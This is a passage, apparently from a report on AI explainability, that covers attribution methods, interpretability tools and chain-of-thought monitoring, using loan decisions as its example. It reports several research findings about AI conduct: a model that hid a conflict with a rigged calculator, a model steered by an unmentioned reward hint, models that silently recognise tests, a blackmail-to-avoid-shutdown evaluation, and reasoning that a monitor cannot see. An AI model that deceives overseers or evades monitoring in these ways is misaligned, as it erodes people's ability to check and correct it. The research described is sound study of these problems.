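Researchers found a more basic fault in some methods by deliberately breaking models. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) examined methods that produce maps highlighting the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a neural network. People had often judged these maps by eye, so an explanation looked good if the network labelled an image "bird" and the map highlighted the bird.

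In one test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that describes the network should change. In the other test, they shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the false labels. A map that reflects what the network learned about images and labels should change here too. They used a large network for recognising objects in photographs and smaller ones for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

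Two methods, gradients and GradCAM, passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps barely changed even when every weight was random. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without a trained model. The result for Integrated Gradients, another popular method, was less clear. The outline of the bird remained visible after much of the network was random, but the signs of the attributions, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the label, no longer matched the original.

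In lending, an explanation method that failed such a test would identify the applicant's debt as the reason for refusal whether the bank ran its real model or one filled with random numbers. The letter to the applicant might still sound sensible, because high debt is a good reason to refuse a loan.

Rudin also argues that saliency maps show which part of a picture a network uses but not what it does with that part. In one of her examples, the map explaining why a picture might show a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the map explaining why it might show a flute. People who publish only the map for the correct label hide this problem.

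*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these tests depend on the images used. Guided Backpropagation also passed when the tasks were specially built so that each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label. It may therefore be unfair to reject a method because of one failure. Passing doesn't prove much either, since a map can change when the network changes and still be wrong about both versions.

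Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes an image classifier designed to show how much each patch of a picture contributes. Its developers randomised its weights and reported that the maps of these contributions changed a great deal. This is a modest standard, but a lender could ask a vendor to show that its explanation software meets it.

### Methods that contradict each other

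A lender that uses several explanation methods to get around the faults of any one may find that they disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen two explanations of the same loan denial, one in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial and another in which it counted against it.

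The interviewees cared whether LIME and SHAP chose the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. They didn't mind if the numbers differed, because the two methods use different scales. Krishna and colleagues turned the interviewees' concerns into six measures of agreement and applied them to six explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP.

They used four datasets. One covered 1,000 German loan applicants, with 20 features each. Another covered 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven features each and labels from COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will reoffend. The other two contained news stories and photographs.

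For the neural network trained on the COMPAS data, ten of the 15 possible pairs of the six methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German loan data, perhaps because its 20 features give the methods more ways to disagree than the seven in the COMPAS data. On the news stories, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words.

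Agreement was both highest and lowest on the photographs. LIME and SHAP, which divided each picture into large regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001, which is practically none. So the level of disagreement depends a good deal on what counts as a feature.

Two explanations can disagree without either being false. In the example with the 40% threshold, a method that measures the effect of a tiny change would correctly give debt a value of zero, because moving from 45% to 44% changes nothing. SHAP would correctly give debt a negative value, because the applicant scored lower than people with less debt. A loan officer who saw both values and didn't know that the methods measure different things wouldn't know which to believe.

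Data scientists don't seem to have a good way of choosing between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues reported that 86% of responses in a second study described arbitrary rules of thumb or no method at all, though that figure comes from only 14 people. Seven had personal preferences, five had no way to decide, and two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful. In the same study, 25 participants compared conflicting explanations of the COMPAS network. Some chose the one that matched their intuition. That approach would favour an explanation that sounds right over one that reveals something odd about the model.

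*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This might produce models that really are simpler to explain. But two methods can agree and both be wrong, so even after changing its model to make them agree, the lender would still need other evidence that the explanations were faithful.

### Attributions that don't tell an applicant what to change

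People may not learn what they want to know from a method, even if it reflects the model and has an exact formula. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studied methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output being explained and the reference average. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects, each input gets the attribution it would have had on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

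Suppose a model scores people only on the share of their available credit that they use. The average score is 0.70, and an applicant who uses 5% gets 0.50. Any complete method must attribute the whole difference of −0.20 to credit use, because it is the only input. But models with these same scores can differ in whether the applicant's score would rise if they used a little more credit or a little less. The applicant can therefore learn from the −0.20 that their credit use hurt their score, but not which change would improve it.

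Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general version of this for models with many inputs. They treated the user as someone running a test, such as whether raising an input would raise the score. The test's sensitivity is how reliably it detects the behaviour when the model has it, and its specificity is how reliably it rules the behaviour out when the model doesn't. For any test that uses only a complete and linear attribution,

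specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip scores 0.5 on both, which exactly meets this limit, so nobody can guarantee that the attribution will do better than a coin flip.

The theorem assumes that the input can vary around the applicant's value and that the reference group includes values outside that neighbourhood. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with a range of behaviours farther away. Ordinary neural networks are rich enough. Someone can then change a model's behaviour far from the applicant to give the attribution any chosen value, while keeping its behaviour near the applicant the same. Linear models aren't rich enough, and SHAP works well on them.

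The guarantee also has to hold for every model in the set, including contrived ones, so the methods might do better on real models. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, one of them about credit approval. They changed inputs one at a time by up to a tenth of their range, recorded how the networks' outputs changed, and checked whether the attributions would have predicted those changes. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, and simple gradients sometimes did much better on tables of data. On images, no method did much better than chance.

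The results count against using SHAP values as advice. Many people read "debt −0.20" as a suggestion to reduce debt, which may be bad advice for complex models. The results don't show that SHAP miscalculates the gap between an applicant and a reference group.

Bilodeau and colleagues also proposed a solution, which is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model many times. They calculated that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether a model is sensitive to small changes in any of ten inputs. The check would raise no false alarms and catch over 90% of the cases, provided that the output can't change too abruptly. This takes little computing for a credit model. To tell applicants how much less debt would have got them approved, a lender could search for the answer directly and then confirm it with one more run.

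This slightly weakens the view that such decisions are technically difficult to explain. Nobody has a dependable way to answer "Why 0.20?" for every complex model and every purpose, but a lender can check the answers to some narrower questions.

### Models that need no separate explanation

Rudin thinks that trying to explain a complex model is a mistake when the stakes are high. She argues that if an explanation matched the model perfectly, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and one that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases. Her argument is too strict for a single decision, because a statement like "with 15% less debt you would have passed" can be true even if it leaves out most of the model. But it is a serious objection to using a surrogate to describe a whole model.

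Rudin's example is a dispute about COMPAS, whose scoring model is secret. Reporters at ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses only those two could produce the same pattern. The approximation might predict COMPAS's scores well and still be wrong about how COMPAS computes them. The pattern could be unjust either way, but the remedy would depend on whether COMPAS used race.

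Cynthia Rudin would use a readable model instead of a complex one. A program called CORELS produced three rules from data collected in Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. For everyone else they predict no arrest. On the Florida data, the rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Using that many factors also makes data-entry errors more likely. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance of containing at least one error.

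The comparison is less decisive than it looks, because COMPAS isn't a complex machine learning model. According to Rudin, experts designed it by hand, and it would probably be readable if its owner published it. Her evidence from predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid is more relevant. The algorithms her team compared on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1% in performance. The team gained much more by reading the models, noticing errors in the data and correcting them, and the most accurate models in the end were simple.

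A lender shouldn't assume that a complex model is more accurate without trying a simple one. Krishna and colleagues provide some support for this, although they didn't set out to test it. On their COMPAS data, logistic regression and a neural network both reached 84% accuracy. On the German loan data, logistic regression reached 74% and the neural network 70%, but there were only 200 test cases, and a bank with millions of records could train a much better network. Davis and colleagues did find a gap of about three percentage points in favour of their complex model. Rudin suggests requiring organisations that introduce black boxes to report how well readable models do on the same task.

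Rudin makes her claim about accuracy mainly for structured data with meaningful features, such as income, age and number of previous arrests. A single pixel in a photograph means nothing on its own. The same is largely true of language, where the effect of a word depends on the words around it. Three rules can predict arrests about as well as COMPAS, but three rules could not translate a letter or summarise a contract.

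She accepts that deep learning has large advantages in computer vision, but argues that developers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. The patch-by-patch classifier from 2025 attempts this. But knowing which patches counted explains much less than following the whole computation, as one can with CORELS. Her alternative could therefore remove the need for many explanation tools in lending and criminal justice, but would reduce that need much less for the large language models that now make up so much of AI.

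### Whether difficulty makes tools scarce

Explaining a single decision faithfully is hard, at least when the model is complex and the question is broad. But there is little sign that this difficulty has caused a shortage of tools by discouraging people from making them. In 2017 Lundberg and Lee brought six existing methods under one formula. A year later Adebayo and colleagues wrote of an "abundance of competing methods", and in 2022 Bilodeau and colleagues described "a sea of interpretability methods". Boetius and colleagues list half a dozen programs just for estimating SHAP values of neural networks.

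The difficulty of explaining complex models may be part of the reason so many explainability tools exist. People can read a three-rule model without LIME, so demand for explanation software comes mostly from models that are hard to explain. Developers can also produce an explanation easily, since LIME needs only a few seconds and no access to the model's internals. Checking whether the explanation is faithful is harder, and researchers still disagree about how to do it. Without an accepted test, a weak method can stay in use for years alongside its replacements. These conditions should lead to many tools of doubtful quality.

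Morley and colleagues made much the same complaint in 2019. The problem had looked mathematically tractable because LIME's objective and the Shapley formula both turn a vague request for reasons into a calculation with a definite answer. But someone still has to make the awkward choices of σ for LIME and the reference group for Shapley values.

Fairness also poses hard technical problems. When groups of borrowers repay at different rates, a lender generally can't satisfy all the popular definitions of fairness at once. Yet fairness tools are among the most common in the OECD catalogue, which suggests that deep technical problems don't keep tools out of catalogues.

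LIME and SHAP work on almost any model, so they are also counterexamples to Papademas and colleagues' suggestion that explanation takes too much custom work for general libraries. Their generality might keep the number of explainability tools in a catalogue low. The SHAP library contains several estimation methods, and a bank, a hospital and an insurer can all use it, so a catalogue may need only one entry for software that thousands of organisations rely on. A checklist for one industry or one country's law would get its own entry.

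The argument that explanations require custom work is stronger for good explanations than for explanations in general. Bilodeau and colleagues concluded that users should define their task precisely before choosing a method. A lender that wants to tell applicants what to change has a different task from a hospital that wants to know whether its model relies on a watermark in an X-ray. Someone has to do that work for each case, and the result may never become a public tool.

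Difficulty could also help explain the lack of procedural tools, for which there is better evidence of a shortage. A fairness checklist can include comparing refusal rates between groups, but an explainability checklist would have to include a way to confirm that the stated reasons are the real ones. Several of the data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues surveyed had no idea how to choose between two conflicting explanations, and one hoped that researchers would "provide some guidance". Difficulty would not explain a lack of training courses, though. A teacher could show loan officers the two sets of figures for the refused applicant in an afternoon, and they would learn to ask which reference group an explanation used.

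## Explaining large language models from their internals and their own words

A credit model returns one score per application, so LIME and SHAP only have to explain a single number. A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Attributing its output to the words it received therefore requires a separate attribution for each new token. If a lender gave a language model a 2,000-token application file and got back a 300-token assessment, a full attribution would contain 600,000 numbers, not counting the effect of the model's earlier words on its later ones.

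Software could summarise those numbers, but even a good summary might not be very informative. If a model is asked for the color of grass and answers "green", an attribution would presumably point to "color" and "grass", which anyone could guess without a tool. It would not explain the steps between the question and the answer.

A rhyme shows how much can happen between a model's input and its output. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Anthropic's models tend to continue with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In 2025 Anthropic researchers found that one of these models, Claude Haiku 3.5, considered end rhymes such as "rabbit" before it wrote any of the second line. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found signs of the same thing in a later model, Claude Opus 4.6.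 An attribution would probably connect "rabbit" to "grab it" and "carrot". That would be correct, but it wouldn't show that the model had the ending ready first and wrote the rest of the line to reach it.

Researchers look for these steps by examining the numbers inside the model or by reading the reasoning that many models now write before they answer.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. It is hard to interpret these by finding one neuron for rabbits and another for loans, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents far more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons.

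Two neurons are enough to show how this could work. Suppose they have to represent three concepts, using these patterns:

- loans = (1, 0)
- rabbits = (−0.50, 0.87)
- grass = (−0.50, −0.87)

The network checks for a concept by multiplying the activations by that concept's pattern, number by number, and adding the results. A text about loans produces the activations (1, 0), so the check gives 1 for loans and −0.50 each for rabbits and grass. If the network treats anything below zero as absent, it gets all three right.

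A person who looks only at the first neuron can't tell rabbits from grass, because its value is −0.50 for both. The arrangement also depends on most concepts being absent most of the time. A text about all three would produce (0, 0), so the network would represent none of them.

### Splitting the activity into features

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller neural network that tries to recover the separate concepts from the mixture. It first converts the activations h into a longer list of feature activities f, and then rebuilds the activations from those features:

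f = max(0, W × h + b)

ĥ = D × f + c

W, D, b and c are numbers that the autoencoder learns. Each column of D is the pattern that belongs to one feature, like the three patterns above. In a common version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term measures how much the rebuilt activations ĥ differ from the real ones. The second penalises the autoencoder for using many features or using them strongly, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to accuracy. If λ were zero, the autoencoder could spread every activation over hundreds of features, and if λ were very high, it would leave out most of the activity.

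In the small network, a text about loans and rabbits gives (0.50, 0.87), the sum of the two patterns. Feature activities of 1 for loans, 1 for rabbits and 0 for grass rebuild this exactly. Activities of 2, 2 and 1 also rebuild it, because equal amounts of all three patterns cancel out. The first term is zero in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish between them. The second term is 2λ for the first answer and 5λ for the second, so training favors the first, which matches what the text was about.

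That works in the example because the right answer uses few features. Nobody has a list of a real model's true features to compare with, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, created artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four leading designs they tested recovered only 7–9% of those features, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. Real activations may be easier or harder to split than artificial ones, but an autoencoder can rebuild activations fairly well from the wrong features, so a good reconstruction score is poor evidence that it has found the features the model uses.

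### How a feature gets a label

Features come without names, so researchers label each one by collecting the snippets of text that activate it most and looking for what the snippets have in common. They can also check which output tokens the feature makes more likely. There are far too many features to do this by hand, so another language model often reads the snippets and writes the label.

A label can fit all the snippets and still mislead. The May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, describes two features that were both active when a model was asked for the color of grass. Both responded to texts about green and made words for green more likely. The researchers then reduced each feature's activity in turn while the model answered. Reducing the first feature's activity did not change the answer, but reducing the second's changed it from "Green"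 to "Red".

The first feature feeds into others related to the six-character codes that programmers use for colors. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, inhibiting this feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF (blue). Both labels were right about the subject, but the researchers needed the experiment to find out which feature produced the word "green".

The researchers then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, in which only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely each was to be the one that mattered. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5. With the text snippets alone, the score was 0.457, only slightly better than guessing. Information about which later features each one feeds into improved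 it to 0.381, and everything together gave 0.355. The researchers chose the groups to be confusing, so labels may do better on ordinary features.

### Tracing one answer

A list of active features is not yet an account of how the model got from the prompt to the answer. For that, researchers connect the features in an attribution graph, a diagram of what influenced what during one response. The method, known as circuit tracing, goes roughly like this:

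1. Run the model on a prompt and record which features are active at each token.
2. Estimate how much each feature contributed to every later feature and to the output.
3. Drop the weak connections until the graph is small enough to read.
4. Inhibit some of the remaining features and check that the output changes as the graph predicts.

In the second step, an earlier feature's contribution to a later one is its activity multiplied by how much the later feature changes per unit of that activity. For example, if a feature has an activity of 4 and an effect of 0.5 per unit, it contributes 2.0, more than the 0.9 from a feature with an activity of 3 and an effect of 0.3 per unit.

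Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such a graph to investigate a strange reply. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a calculator, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Someone reading the reply would assume the calculator had returned 491. According to the graph, the model had already worked out the answer while reading the question. A feature for numbers ending in 91, from that earlier calculation, outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92, from the calculator's result.

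This is close to what people want from an explanation, because it gives the cause of a particular output, and that cause isn't visible in the text. Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpreting models, has also worked through the method in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. Starting with a known mechanism is useful because it provides a right answer to compare the graph with. But each graph covers only one response to one prompt, and any faults in the features it is made of become faults in the graph. For example, the graph leaves out any activity that the autoencoder missed.

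### Google DeepMind's negative results

By 2025 much of the field had invested in sparse autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the features helped with a task that was useful in itself. They chose detecting harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised with a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around a model's safeguards. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, which came from different collections and used jailbreaks that were not in the training set.

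The comparison was with a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, much like the first step of the two-input loan formula. It doesn't use features. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector that used the single best feature couldn't fit even the training prompts. One that used about 20 features did well on prompts similar to its training prompts but clearly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

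The team also trained a linear probe on the reconstructed activations ĥ instead of the original ones, and this probe also did much worse on the new prompts. The autoencoder had apparently discarded some of the information needed to recognise a harmful request.

Smith and colleagues point out that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the autoencoder could be working as intended while the probe picks up a mixture of concepts. The probe also doesn't explain anything, because it flags a request without indicating what about it was harmful. The autoencoder's features helped the researchers notice that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets, so a detector could have learned the formatting instead of the intent.

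Even so, the team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and suspected that the field had put too much effort into them. This was partly because other groups had reported disappointing results on other tasks, and the successes were mostly in narrow or contrived settings. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described the team's broader change from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving specific problems and measuring whether the work helped.

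### Descriptions in plain language

Some newer methods skip the list of features and turn activations directly into sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic built natural language autoencoders out of two language models. One, the verbalizer V, receives the activations h for a single token and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The other, the reconstructor R, sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activations. Training adjusts both to reduce the average error

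L = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 means it is perfect. The autoencoders in the study scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so their error was 20–40% of the error from guessing the average.

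The formula does not reward descriptions for being true, or even readable. The two models could therefore develop a private code that works perfectly but looks like gibberish, and some early runs did produce garbled text. The researchers prevented this by first training both models on summaries that another Claude model had written. They also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

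One of the better results helped explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not change the reply's language, though an attribution to input words might well have identified "vodka" as the cause. The researchers guessed that the training data contained questions translated into English but paired with answers in the original language, and they found such examples when they looked.

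#### False details

The descriptions also contain many false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentions. General themes were right more often than specific details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens, so the researchers looked for themes and repeated claims. They could establish these patterns only for claims about the text, which anyone can check, because there is usually nothing against which to check claims about the model's internal processing.

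The researchers could test a description by editing it and checking whether the model's behavior changed to match. In the description for the rhyme, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", along with related words such as "carrots". They then used the reconstructor to convert both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model stopped ending its line with "rabbit", but it ended with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time. This is decent evidence that the description had captured something the model was using.

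A more basic worry is that the verbalizer is itself a language model whose internals nobody can read. It might infer something plausible from the activations that the original model never inferred. Post-hoc explanations of a credit model have the same faithfulness problem, but here the explanation comes from a second black box. Sparse autoencoders are simpler and less likely to produce unfounded explanations.

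The problem may be worse for activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, because a question contains hints about which answers would sound right. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded their questions slightly, the oracles' scores changed by as much as 10%. One oracle, asked about a response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, made up an irrelevant story about memorable brand names.

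Another recent method from Anthropic, the Jacobian lens, produces words rather than sentences. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in one set changes when a number in another set changes slightly. The lens averages many such tables to estimate which concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Some positions in a text give very noisy tables that distort the average. The October issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an improved version that sorts the activations into clusters and mostly discards those that give noisy tables. In Anthropic's tests, this version was better than the original at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

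### What the model writes about its own reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It is in plain language and takes no extra work to read. It looks like an explanation, but it may not match what the model computed.

A language model's written reasoning should sometimes reflect how it reached its answer. The model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only so much calculation for each token. If a problem needs more than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as a person does with long multiplication, which makes the text part of the computation. On easier problems, the model can reach the answer internally, and the written steps may have little to do with how it got there.

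Researchers can test this by adding something to a prompt that changes the answer and checking whether the model mentions it. In a small test of this kind, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, and it always gave one. They then added a line of code to its instructions implying that even numbers would earn a reward. The model now almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the reward did appear in the descriptions of its activations. When the researchers edited those descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty, and adjusted the activations to match, the model gave odd numbers much more often.

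The experiment is neat, but small changes to the prompt altered the result, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it reliably with the public version of the model. The sample reply is also just "42", which is too short to explain much.

A model's written reasoning can also contradict its final answer. In a fault that researchers call answer thrashing, Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly gave a wrong answer, such as 48, even though its written calculations kept arriving at 24. A reader who trusted the reasoning would not have predicted the answer it gave.

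*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, presents a larger test suite, developed at OpenAI, that measures how well a monitor can detect a model's behavior from its chain of thought. They report that such monitoring has worked well for catching misbehavior, but that changes in how developers train models could make it less effective. Their metric, g-mean², multiplies the monitor's sensitivity by its specificity. A monitor that catches 80% of the cases in which a hint changed the answer and clears 90% of the rest scores 0.72. Flagging cases by coin flip scores 0.25, and flagging every case scores 0.

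A monitor can do well on this measure even if the reasoning is not a complete explanation, because it only needs enough information from the text to tell the two kinds of case apart. An applicant who wanted the main reasons for a refusal would need more than that.

#### Harder problems without visible steps

Models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their working. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before their release, reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. According to AISI figures reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without written working. The limit for the models AISI had tested earlier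 was about 6 minutes.

These times are estimates of how hard the problems are, but the difference is large enough to weaken the best argument for trusting written reasoning, which is that a model needs the text to reach a difficult answer. A loan decision takes less calculation than a 40-minute competition problem. A model like this could probably assess an application without writing out any reasoning, so anything it did write might not be needed for the decision.

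Comparing a model's text with its activations can suggest what the model leaves out of its text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 was treating a conversation as a test. They examined 16 evaluations, describing the activations at 50 random tokens in each response. The method flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions, which they took as the approximate false alarm rate. It flagged more than 5% of the responses in ten of the evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model's text never mentioned a test.

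In one evaluation, where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the text revealed more than the activations did. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from responses of several thousand, but even the descriptions for tokens right beside the written remarks about a test showed no sign of it. The activations therefore aren't simply a fuller version of the text, and an investigator would want both.

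### Where Anthropic's team stands

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break models down into understandable parts and describe how all the parts interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team's priorities have shifted substantially over the past year, toward work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months and toward research that describes models at other levels of detail.

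One reason is that models' written reasoning has become less useful as evidence. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and Lindsey notes that OpenAI has reported a similar change between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Another reason is that models have done things their developers didn't want, including attacking real computer systems, and the causes have to be investigated. The team has put a lot of effort into these investigations.

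Google DeepMind and Anthropic have thus both moved from trying to explain everything to answering particular questions, as Bilodeau and colleagues advised for feature attribution. They are two of the teams best placed to build a general tool that explains any output of a large language model to anyone, and they now support that idea less.

### Open tools and closed models

Researchers have nonetheless released a good deal of software. Neuronpedia, a public website for examining the insides of models, hosts much of it.

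| Software | What a user gets | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language autoencoders | English descriptions of activations | Ready-made for some open models, including Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B; users can train their own for others |
| Sparse autoencoders on Neuronpedia | Features with automatic labels and example texts | Open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo families, among others |
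| Improved Jacobian lens | Concepts at intermediate layers | Published code, and a demonstration on an open Qwen model |
| OpenAI's monitorability tests | Datasets and code for testing written reasoning | Models whose reasoning the user can read |

The last entry dates from April 2026, when Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of their datasets.

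Anyone can try the descriptions on Neuronpedia without a powerful computer. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) gives the default limit for programmers as 120 requests an hour, each covering up to 16 tokens. The resulting 1,920 tokens an hour are enough for a short conversation but not for a bank's daily correspondence. Training a new autoencoder takes much more computing power. For Gemma 3 27B, the main stage occupied 16 high-end graphics chips for a day and a half. Even after training, the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every token it describes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a text longer than about ten thousand tokens.

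Quality control of the descriptions is also at an early stage. Lin and Chanin ask the public for tests that are reliable and hard to game. They found that a verbalizer can sometimes write passable labels for a sparse autoencoder's features, but they say they don't know why.

The first three kinds of software in the table need a model's activations, which can't be calculated without its weights. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the weights of their leading models. An outside researcher can study Gemma or Qwen in detail but has to rely on Anthropic's staff for an account of what happened inside Claude. Here, the lack of transparency directly limits explainability. A lender that wanted to examine its language model this way would have to choose an open one or persuade the developer to do the work.

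Access to written reasoning is also restricted. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the access that vendors' documentation described in May 2026. OpenAI gave customers summaries of a model's reasoning but not the original text, and some of Anthropic's models left the reasoning out by default. Google let users view the reasoning in one of its development tools. A customer who receives only a summary can doubt both whether the reasoning reflects the computation and whether the summary reflects the reasoning.

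The OECD catalogue may undercount explainability tools of this kind. Papademas and colleagues counted 938 tools in July 2025, before the natural language autoencoders, the improved Jacobian lens and OpenAI's datasets appeared in 2026. Sparse autoencoders are older, but the catalogue's automatic process collects only popular GitHub projects, so a specialised library with a few hundred expert users might be missing unless someone submitted it.

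Adding all of it to the catalogue would do little to help the people who most lack explanations. Nearly everything in the table is technical, and its users are mostly researchers and auditors of AI systems.

### What an applicant could use

Suppose the lender replaces its credit model with a language model that reads the whole application file and recommends approval or refusal. The model recommends refusal, and the applicant asks why. A graph of features would be useless to them, and so would a paragraph from a verbalizer that might contain invented details. They could read the model's written reasoning, perhaps that their debts were too high for their income, but they couldn't tell from the text alone whether it was true.

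The lender can test the stated reason as it would with a credit model, by changing the debt in the file and running the model again. This works on a closed model too. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so the lender should run each version many times. If the model recommended refusal in 90 of 100 runs with the real debt and in 20 of 100 with a debt 15% lower, the lender could tell the applicant that the lower debt would probably have led to a different recommendation.

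Its weakness is that somebody has to think of what to change. A lender would naturally test income and debt, but might not think to test the applicant's phrasing. A model could use phrasing to guess the applicant's first language, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with users when it answered English speakers in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their descriptions of a model's activations can reveal traits such as a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer them from context. An auditor who found an applicant's gender in the activations, though the file never stated it, would have good reason to look further.

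An active gender feature would only be a reason to investigate further. It might have no effect on the recommendation, just as the first of the two "green" features was active but had no effect on the answer. To check, the auditor would have to rewrite the file to suggest a different gender, run the model again and see whether the recommendation changed.

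## The view that law and cost favour disclosure over explanation

On this view, explainability tools are scarce mainly because few people have reason to pay for them. A lender that could explain its refusals, for example, may decide that doing so isn't worth the money. Papademas and colleagues suggest something like this when they write that tools exist for what is "easiest or most demanded", while newer, harder or "less mandated" areas lag behind.

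A company can describe a model once, but it needs new reasons for every decision. Suppose the lender refuses 50,000 people a year. One document about the model serves all of them, as well as the regulator and the loan officers. At the three seconds per output that LIME needed in 2016, a laptop could compute reasons for all the refusals in about 42 hours. But staff also have to choose the method's settings, check that the reasons match the model and answer applicants who dispute them. Checking one letter in a hundred, at half an hour each, would take 250 hours a year, and staff would have to repeat the checks for each new model.

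Disclosure can also use a standard form, because the same boxes for purpose, training data and accuracy work for a loan model and for a program that reads X-rays. An inspector doesn't need to understand the model to see whether a company has filled in the form, but must run the model to check an explanation. In its July 2026 amendments to the AI Act, the European Union told the Commission to create a simplified documentation form for smaller companies, and the EU's AI Office to draw up a questionnaire for assessing effects on fundamental rights. Catalogues can list each new form as another procedural tool.

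### What a model card can tell a refused applicant

The best-known form is the model card, which Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2019. The table shows what the applicant with the score of 0.20 could learn from each of the card's nine sections, and a related question the section would not answer.

| Section | A question it can answer | A question it can't answer |
|---|---|---|
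| Model details | Which version scored me, and who built it? | How did it turn my application into 0.20? |
| Intended use | Did the lender design it for loans like mine? | Did it work properly on my application? |
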